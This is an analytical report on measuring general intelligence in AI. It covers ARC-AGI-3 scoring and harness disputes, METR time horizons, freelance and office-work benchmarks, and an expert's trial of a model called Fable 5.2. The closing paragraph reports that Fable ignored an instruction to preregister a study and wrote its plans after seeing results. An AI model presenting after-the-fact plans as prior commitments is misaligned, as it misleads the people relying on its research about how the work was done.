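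Raven's matrices can lead to the opposite error. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people on the picture version, but when testers describe the same puzzles in words, the models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A low score on the pictures usually means that a person with normal eyesight had trouble finding the rule, whereas in these models it seems to indicate trouble seeing the picture. Anyone who saw only the picture score could easily conclude that the model couldn't reason. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by making each version worth two marks, and GPT-5 got two of the four.

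Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the objection. They acknowledge that on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts people's scores on other tests but may not predict an AI's, so they give it the same 10 percent weight as every other ability and treat a Raven's score as evidence of inductive reasoning, not of overall intelligence. Their total therefore doesn't depend on human correlations holding for machines, though it does depend on a list of abilities that psychologists derived from those correlations. They defend the list on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a weak defence if the aim is to find the best description of a machine's mind, but a reasonable one if the aim is to check whether a machine can do what people do.

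Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, want to know what a system can do, not how it does it, so they don't count an unfamiliar method against it. Private questions in several formats should catch many shortcuts. They also expect AI to have abilities that their list omits, such as perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

### Whether abilities come apart in AI

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, although critics of human tests often suggest that abilities which are correlated in people are not correlated in AI. Krakauer treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as test takers and collected their scores on standard AI benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs were positively correlated. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90 percent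 of the variation in scores, far more than in humans. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the figure at about 66 percent.

So a model that beats its rivals on one of these benchmarks tends to beat them on the others, partly because later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. A researcher who tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together would find a close correlation between spelling and long division scores for the same reason. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor still accounted for 77 percent. Developers also train their models on much the same text and try to improve on the same benchmarks, which could produce correlations without any shared underlying ability.

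Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among models released after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. He acknowledges that the second figure comes from four models. Unrelated scores for four models on four tests would give about 60 percent on average, so the drop is very weak evidence that the common factor is weakening.

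He also subtracted the common factor to see which benchmarks were still positively correlated. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic problems with computer programming. If that pattern is real, mathematical abilities are grouped differently in AI models than in the CHC model. Most of the other correlations became negative, which he takes as a sign that the common factor had been hiding specialised abilities. But the average correlation he found, −0.24, is close to the −0.25 that results from subtracting any factor to which five tests contribute almost equally, whatever abilities the models have.

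Even a very strong common factor wouldn't show that AI has no gaps compared with people. Correlations depend on differences among the models, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. If every model scores zero on memory storage, that test can't correlate with anything, and the analysis has to leave it out. GPT-5's profile reveals the weakness because its scores compare the model with people instead of with other models.

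Doubts about a test's validity matter least when the tested task is useful in its own right. Raven's puzzles are useful only as a sign of something else, because no job requires people to complete patterns of shapes. But people do need to remember things like an address someone mentioned two days ago, and a system that can't do this lacks an ability that people have, whatever psychologists call it. Most of the tests in both frameworks fall between these cases. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work, and that anyone planning to use a system for a particular job should also test it on that job.

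## Experiments with tasks new to both humans and AI

A high score on a psychological test is weaker evidence of ability if the model has practised thousands of similar questions. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to avoid this problem by inventing tasks that are new to both people and AI systems and comparing how well each learns them. The designers look for tasks that people can learn easily and AI can't, so these tests are the closest thing to an experimental programme for the gap argument.

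François Chollet's original puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people spend on average about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and about five minutes on one from the second. In March 2026 the foundation released the full version of ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games without instructions that it had previewed the summer before.

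### What a player has to work out

The player sees a square of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until they act. They have to discover what the keys do, which shape they control (if any) and what counts as winning. The designers are allowed to assume that players know objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals, but not to use letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green for "go".

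Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In one game, BP35, players have to discover that gravity sometimes pulls upwards and that clicking a green support removes it.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If an AI system takes $a_l$ actions to finish level $l$ and the human baseline is $h_l$, its score for that level is

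$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Because of the square, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the system finishes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

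The first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. Suppose a system finishes four of six levels. The weights add up to 21, and the finished levels account for 10 of that, so the system scores 48 percent if it matches the baseline and 12 percent if it takes twice as many actions.

Counting actions measures how much experience of a game a player needed, which is one of the quantities in Chollet's definition of intelligence. It does not measure what the player knew beforehand or how much the player thought, so a model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score.

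### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize reports 458 participants and 135 finished games. The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, presumably because it includes games left out of the benchmark. The participants varied in age, education, income and occupation, but the foundation didn't try to match them to the wider population. Nobody told them that the sessions were related to AI.

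Participants received about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a reminder to wrap up after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. They played about nine games in a session. The foundation excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

About ten people tried each game, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level. Designers revised or dropped the others, which is partly why people can solve all of the games.

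The foundation has published results for the 25 public games, which it made easier than the other 110. Individual players often failed even these.

| Share of players who finished the game | Public games | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | r11l (10 of 10 players) |
| More than half, but not all | 5 | cd82 (8 of 11) |
| Half | 4 | tr87 (6 of 12) |
| More than a quarter, but less than half | 11 | lp85 (15 of 54) |
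| A quarter or less | 4 | bp35 (2 of 14) |

Altogether, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The headline of ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," compares two different measures. The 100 percent is the share of games that at least two people in a small group could finish, however many actions they took, while the 0.26 percent is one AI system's efficiency score.

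On other tests, too, a group solves more tasks than its average member. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of far-fetched analogies on similar grids, 80 undergraduates got 58 to 69 percent of their answers right, depending on how the researchers treated typos. But more than 93 percent of the tasks were solved by at least two students.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a better figure for an individual. Using the foundation's records of people playing the public games, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 percent on the scale used for AI. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but 48 percent is plausible for a group that finished 42 percent of its games and got part of the way through others.

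Both figures probably understate what people could do if they kept trying. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, well short of the time limit. With only $5 at stake, a puzzled player may have preferred to move on to the next game.

The human baseline $h_l$ is also more demanding than it sounds. It was originally the second-best player's number of actions on each level, but in April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median so that one lucky run would matter less. The median includes only players who finished the level. Only two of the 14 people who tried BP35 finished its last level, so the typical player would have scored zero there. An AI system that matched the baseline on every level of every game would do much better than a typical adult.

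### The scores

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both began with AI far behind people, and in both cases most of the difference disappeared quickly.

| Test | Date | Best AI score | System or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3% | Leading models of the time |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24% | Winner of a competition with limited computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 | Above 90% | Leading models of the time |
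| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from 55 "semi-private" games that only the foundation can run.

The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores may exaggerate how much better AI became at unfamiliar puzzles. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC puzzles use, though nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The foundation concluded that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. It suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer really new. ARC-AGI-3's designers therefore made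 the private games unlike the public ones.

That makes Astra's result harder to dismiss. Even with the standard harness, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent, while the average person scored an estimated 48 percent on an easier set of games. The average person would probably have done worse on the harder set. But the games may have been less new to Astra than to the human testers, who had never seen anything of the kind. OpenAI was studying its previous model's attempts at the public games in July, and a developer can invent any number of similar games for training. Nobody outside the company can rule out that OpenAI did this.

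ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. It now says this is still true of systems that try moves by brute force. It says the best models, however, tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. Under the more favourable of two harnesses, Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize accepts that the model surpassed human parity by this measure.

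People still learned the games far more cheaply. The foundation paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, which is nearly 27 times as much. Astra would therefore fall short if machines had to match human costs as well as human action counts.

### The dispute over the 99.9 percent

That best run scored 99.9 percent, the figure OpenAI announced at the model's launch. Missing just the last level of one ten-level game would have lowered the score by about 0.3 points, so Astra must have finished all 55 games. The foundation measured both scores itself, but with different harnesses.

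The standard harness treats every company's models alike, giving them each position as text and letting them pass notes to themselves from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI objected to the harness discarding all the private reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move. Sol could still see past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

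The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, includes both changes. Astra did better with it at every setting. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent, compared with 62.7 percent under the standard harness at maximum effort. The runs were also faster and used fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

There is a good case for counting the higher score. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and they would also have done badly if they had forgotten their plans after each key press. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, and OpenAI's customers use the same features for ordinary work.

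Some objections to counting Astra's 99.9 percent concern comparisons with other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared that score with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, critics also object that rival developers can't use the adapter. The Next Web replies that any developer can call the features the adapter relies on. Presumably both are right, since anyone can use those features with OpenAI's models, but a rival can't use them with its own model.

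ARC Prize also objects that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself which thoughts to write down, and should therefore solve the games under the standard harness. This is reasonable to want from a machine, but the human testers never had to decide what to write down, because they had no notepads and didn't need any.

The Next Web also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse AI companies of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. That complaint applies less here, because the foundation ran the tests itself and published twelve results, six for each harness. All six results with the Provider Adapter were above 96 percent.

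The adapter also differs from harnesses built for these games. The foundation showed the problem with these by releasing one that replays recorded human moves and so scores 100 percent on the public games. In a more realistic case, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. Outside researchers can test their harnesses only on the 25 public games, as *Schema* (2026) explains, so near-perfect scores from such projects show little about performance on unfamiliar games.

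The 62.7 percent figure is therefore better for comparing companies' models, but the 99.9 percent figure is more relevant to whether people can learn these games and AI can't, because it comes from conditions closer to those the people had. The foundation now labels results from both harnesses on its leaderboard.

### Different ways of learning the same games

People and AI models can get the same score while learning in different ways. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk aloud while playing the public games. They analysed 144 successful games by 64 participants and compared them with records of AI models, including 119 successful games by models with specially built harnesses.

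People were more likely than the models to explore without a theory. Open exploration of something unfamiliar made up 41 percent of the actions people took to gain information, compared with 11 percent for the models. People also used rougher descriptions, which appeared in half of their games and 14 percent of the models' games. For example, one participant noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how long the enemy took to respond. The models more often recorded exact coordinates and distances.

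The models needed less exposure to a rule before they understood it. On average, people first described a rule correctly about 91 actions after first triggering it, and models after about 24. This difference is hard to interpret because the researchers asked people to explain their thoughts in detail rather than finish quickly, and people can understand a rule before they mention it. The comparison also leaves out everyone who gave up. The researchers used an AI model to label most of the records, although 97 of the 100 such labels they checked by hand were correct.

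Rough descriptions are a disadvantage in a small world where every rule is exact, but they may help where nobody could record every detail, as in a busy kitchen. Liu and colleagues suggest testing this with worlds too complicated to model cell by cell. They also propose games with rules that contradict common sense, effects that appear only after a delay, and devices that players must assemble from parts. If AI failed at these while people succeeded, that would suggest the present games happened to suit the way models learn.

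### What a gap proves, and what closing it proves

Kamradt's test rules out AGI if there is a single problem that people can solve and AI can't. Solving that problem, or 55 games, wouldn't prove that an AI is AGI, because people can do many other things. ARC Prize uses this reasoning when it declines to call Astra AGI. It describes the games as narrow in scope and format, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

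The games don't test some abilities that psychologists do. A person usually plays one for a few minutes, so the score doesn't measure whether a system would remember the game a week later. GPT-5 scored zero for this kind of memory on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and would still score zero if it got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

A failure shows that AGI is absent only if the fault lies in the AI system rather than in the test. Sol first scored 13.3 percent on the public games, but it scored 38.3 percent once the harness let it remember its own reasoning. Most of the gap between its original score and the average person's estimated 48 percent therefore came from the harness rather than from poor learning.

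The form of the input may also matter. The foundation says that people and AI received identical information, but people saw coloured shapes while the models received 4,096 cells as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation responds by citing the Duke experiment, in which a model went from zero to 97.1 percent with no change in the format. However, the Duke harness let the model write programs to search and transform its record of the game, which may be how it coped with the format.

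A gap is therefore convincing when it remains after reasonable changes to the test. The harness may have caused part of the gap in early 2026, but a score of half a percent was far below what a typical person would get. By September, the remaining gap on these games depended mainly on which harness people preferred and whether they compared Astra with one person or the best of ten.

### Whether the goalposts moved

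After Astra's result, the foundation said it was already considering its next test. A sceptic could say this will go on forever. If someone can always answer a machine's success with "but it hasn't passed the next test", no result would ever count as AGI.

The philosopher Karl Popper observed that a single example can prove a claim that something exists somewhere, but no finite search can refute it. "There is still a task that people can do and AI can't" is a claim of that kind, so nobody can strictly refute it. The foundation's more specific claims can be refuted. In March 2026 it was claiming, in effect, that people could learn these particular games efficiently and AI couldn't, and Astra refuted that claim within six months.

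Designing a new test doesn't move the goalposts if the definition of AGI stays the same. The test is another sample of the tasks the definition covers, just as a driving examiner can choose a new route without changing what it means to be able to drive. The foundation kept its definition, and it had called the gap a moving target months before Astra appeared, so it didn't invent that idea to explain away an unwelcome result.

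Critics still have some grounds for complaint. The foundation hadn't changed its definition of AGI, but its publicity implied that the games covered more of that definition than they did. On its 2025 launch page, the foundation called *ARC-AGI-3* the first test to measure "human-like intelligence in AI" and said that AGI would arrive when a machine matched human learning efficiency. In April 2026 it described action counts as its first formal measure of learning efficiency. A reader could easily have concluded that a machine that beat people by this measure would be AGI.

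A change in what the next test measures would be a more serious problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version so far as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In September, though, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself. Most people can't build a better AI system, and few make important inventions. If AI failed such a test, it would lack a valuable ability, but the failure wouldn't show that ordinary people are more general than AI. Treating it as evidence that AGI is absent really would move the goalposts, because it would compare AI with an expert or with humanity as a whole instead of with the typical adult.

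### When a failed search would count as parity

Biologists face a similar problem when deciding whether a species is extinct. They can't inspect every square metre of forest, so the International Union for Conservation of Nature presumes a species extinct when exhaustive surveys in the right places and at the right times find no individuals. Occasionally someone finds a survivor and biologists correct the record, but the possibility of a mistake doesn't make "extinct" meaningless.

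A comparable standard for AGI would have to specify which kinds of tasks to test. Astra's 55 games illustrate how much a run of successes proves. Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of failing a game chosen at random from all those the same designers might produce. Its chance of finishing 55 in a row is $(1-p)^{55}$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.053. By the usual statistical standard, the run is good evidence that Astra would fail no more than about one in 19 such games. Lowering that limit to one in 100 would take about 300 successes in a row. But no run of such games, however long, could show that the system would learn to run a warehouse or comfort a child.

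The search would therefore need people from many fields, ideally with a cash reward for every gap they found. Before starting, they would have to agree on which humans to compare the AI with. If they chose typical adults, it might be fair to use only tasks that at least nine in ten adults can learn in an hour. Of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, only r11l had a human success rate that high. The searchers would also have to commit to an AI system and its harness before anyone wrote the tasks. Some tasks should last for weeks, because a search confined to short games would miss failures of memory.

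People who search for these tasks should also publish their unsuccessful ideas, so that others can count how many attempts it takes to find a gap. That number would measure how close AI is to parity, and unlike ARC scores, it wouldn't drop back to near zero with each new version of the test. If one in three new tasks exposes a gap, AI is clearly less general than people, but if a thousand searchers need a year to find one odd example, the claim that people are more general is still technically true but no longer important.

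No such record exists yet, but how long the ARC tests stayed hard for AI gives a rough indication. The best scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 percent for about five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months before a model finished every semi-private game. Companies now work much harder on such tests, which explains part of the difference, but it has clearly become more difficult to design a self-contained puzzle that people can learn and AI can't.

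Gaps in AI's abilities are still easy to find outside puzzles. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test in which models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Each model had five practice runs at a task before being tested in unfamiliar rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model from OpenAI, scored highest, with 71 out of 100. But Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and that in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack.

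Almost any adult can load a washing machine by hand. That shows a gap between people and AI if the foundation's definition of AGI includes physical skills, but it doesn't show that people are better at learning to control an unfamiliar body. To test that, Artificial Analysis would have to give people the same simulated robot, have them control it through code, and measure how much laundry they loaded after five practice runs.

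## Comparisons on real work

Paid work is a good place to look for gaps between people and AI, because nobody designed it to be hard for machines. It ranges from editing wedding videos to preparing tax returns, and clients already have ways of telling whether it was done well. Several groups now give AI systems the same tasks as paid professionals, and their results vary widely. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71 percent of comparisons on one benchmark and in 2.5 percent of projects on another.

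### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI's progress on work is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model should be able to finish with a given reliability. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

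To find out how long the tasks take people, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

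Here $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time an expert needs, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the value of $t$ at which $(t/h)^b$ equals one quarter.

That value can be far below $h$. In February 2026 the 50 percent horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, but its 80 percent horizon was only 1 hour and 3 minutes. A correction in March lowered the longer figure to about 12 hours. The February figures imply that $b$ is about 0.53, so halving the length of a task improves the odds of success by only about 44 percent. Moving from even odds to four to one (80 percent) takes almost four halvings. Extending the same curve to 99 percent reliability would give a horizon of about nine seconds, though that figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon,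 because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

The odds improve so slowly because a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

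In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Testers need plenty of tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had acknowledged in January that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. When only a handful of tasks are hard enough, the result on one of them can move the estimate by many hours.

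A longer horizon is also weak evidence of breadth. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore complete programming tasks that take a person 16 hours and still fail at tasks in another field that take a person ten minutes, about a hundredth as long.

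Even within software, METR compares agents with skilled people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might finish much faster. METR also chooses tasks that a computer can score, and has found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result.

### Commissioned projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers much more varied work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built it from projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, sound effects, jewellery designs and data analysis.

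Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on freelance projects. The team began with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

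*Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, reported the benchmark's first results in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has since improved on that score, and thezvi's review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes the gain as large and important.

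Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent, because the agents' working conditions also improved. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Giving AI good tools is fair, since the freelancers had them too.

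Even Fable 5's better work could have flaws that a casual viewer might miss. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was misshapen and unfinished.

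The RLI results also cast doubt on time horizons as a general measure of AI's ability. The automation rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the freelancers' hours rose, whereas it would have fallen if long tasks were harder for AI in every field. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

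Each RLI project compares the AI with someone who does that kind of work for a living, and nobody has given all 240 projects to one person. If the projects fell evenly into the 23 categories, a freelancer who could do everything in one category and nothing in the others would score about 4 percent, less than a third of Fable 5's score. Real freelancers are more versatile, and many could learn a new program in a month, but an adult with no relevant training would probably fail almost every project at first. The RLI therefore shows that a workforce of specialists can do more than one AI system, but not that one person can.

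In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd defends comparing AI with specialists. He says it isn't very interesting for AI to beat randomly selected people, because employers don't hire at random. This is a good reason to use specialists when predicting which jobs AI could take over, but a weaker one when asking whether a person is more general than AI.

### Office work across occupations

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons when the benchmark came out, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 percent that December.

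GPT-5.2's two scores come from different settings, but that can't explain a difference of nearly 70 points. The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the AI has all the relevant information at the start. Many RLI projects require it to operate specialised programs and check how something looks, sounds or moves. GDPval is also less broad than its 44 occupations make it look, because lawyers, accountants and nurse managers all spend time writing documents, so a system that writes good documents can do well in all three occupations.

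*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers more evidence that AI has become broad within written work. The study tested whether AI's abilities jump suddenly on narrow groups of tasks or improve gradually across many. It used a US government catalogue of what workers do to assemble more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It found mostly gradual, widespread improvement. But it included only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, so the results don't show whether improvement extends to work outside text.

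GDPval's newer results are harder to compare with human performance because many come from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version, which ranks AI systems against one another. thezvi notes that Claude Opus 5.5 is still ahead of Fable 5.2 on it, but that ranking can't show whether either model is better than an accountant.

An AI judge can also overrate AI work. The Center for AI Safety built one for the RLI and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But to recognise the fake bathroom, an evaluator had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and the judge was no better at using such programs than the models it was judging.

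Even excellent scores from human judges wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the benchmarks RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI to become more useful as its scores on all three improve, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate digital professions from start to finish. The RLI, for instance, excludes work that requires talking to the client, though many freelancers spend a good part of a project finding out what the client wants.

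A machine can change a job without doing all of it, though. 4gravitons compares AGI to the word processor, which transformed secretarial work without doing everything secretaries did in the 1960s. On this view, AGI is a product that does enough of the tasks people are now paid to do that hiring a person for them no longer makes economic sense. AGI in this sense could arrive while people can still do many things it can't.

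### Finished and partly finished tasks

Some benchmarks give credit for partly finished work, which can make AI seem much closer to doing a job than it is. OSWorld tests whether AI can use ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 scored 89 percent with partial credit but fully completed only 55 percent of the tasks, according to thezvi.

Both can be true. If a task had five independent steps and the AI got each one right 89 percent of the time, it would get all five right about 56 percent of the time. The lower number is often more relevant to an employer, because an expense claim with the wrong account number is useless even if every other box is correct. The higher number matters more when someone will check the work anyway and can correct a small mistake.

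Computer science students completed about 72 percent of the tasks in the original OSWorld tests, from 2024. That figure doesn't apply to the newer tasks, but it shows that human performance on such tests can be well below 100 percent.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents' Last Exam* that AI's success on other benchmarks hasn't led to much economically valuable use in many professions because those benchmarks don't test sustained performance on real work. Their benchmark consists of long professional tasks with verifiable results. At its release, common AI setups fully completed an average of 2.6 percent of the hardest group of tasks.

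In November, Google reported in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model scored 75.8 percent on version 1.1 of the test. A month earlier, it had reported 39.5 percent for another model, Gemini 4 Argon. The two scores are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI nearly doubled its ability to do professional work in a few weeks. According to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, a page that collects published scores, Neon's score is an average that includes partial credit, while Argon's is the share of tasks it completely passed. The two models also used different harnesses.

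The two ways of scoring give very different results. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, a smaller model from the Chinese company MiniMax averaged 55 percent with partial credit but completely passed only 29.6 percent of tasks. Argon's 39.5 percent therefore gives a better idea than Neon's 75.8 percent of how often a leading system finishes the work. But even the complete pass rate doesn't show how many tasks a typical professional would finish in the five hours Google allowed its models, because it compares the AI's work with a required result.

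### Open-ended research

Research is harder to score than an expense claim because part of the job is deciding what counts as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' results. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the same projects, with a similar outcome.

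Two projects are too few to estimate how often AI research fails. The authors knew the questions better than anyone else, but they may have judged the agents' work by how closely it followed their own approach. The case studies do show that an agent can do all the programming in a research project without producing research that an expert accepts. Models released since July may do better.

### One expert's trial of Fable 5.2

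Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. He used a limited definition of AGI, which requires a system to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual work they can do on a computer. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most complete jobs. He concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "jagged AGI".

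Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard, with a knob and a few light-up keys, into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read input from the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt.

Mollick also asked Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects before bidding opened. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issue. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had come up with the plan. But some of the systems the business needed didn't exist yet, and he stopped before finding out whether Fable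 could run it.

The weaknesses were harder to describe than ordinary errors. Mollick asked Fable to create a fun version of a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Its first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, it made a childish game that involved ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

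Fable had a related problem with an economics paper. It found that new company registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17 percent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the research was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also told it to preregister the study, or publicly commit to a method before seeing the results. Fable didn't, and it wrote some of the plans after it had earlier results.

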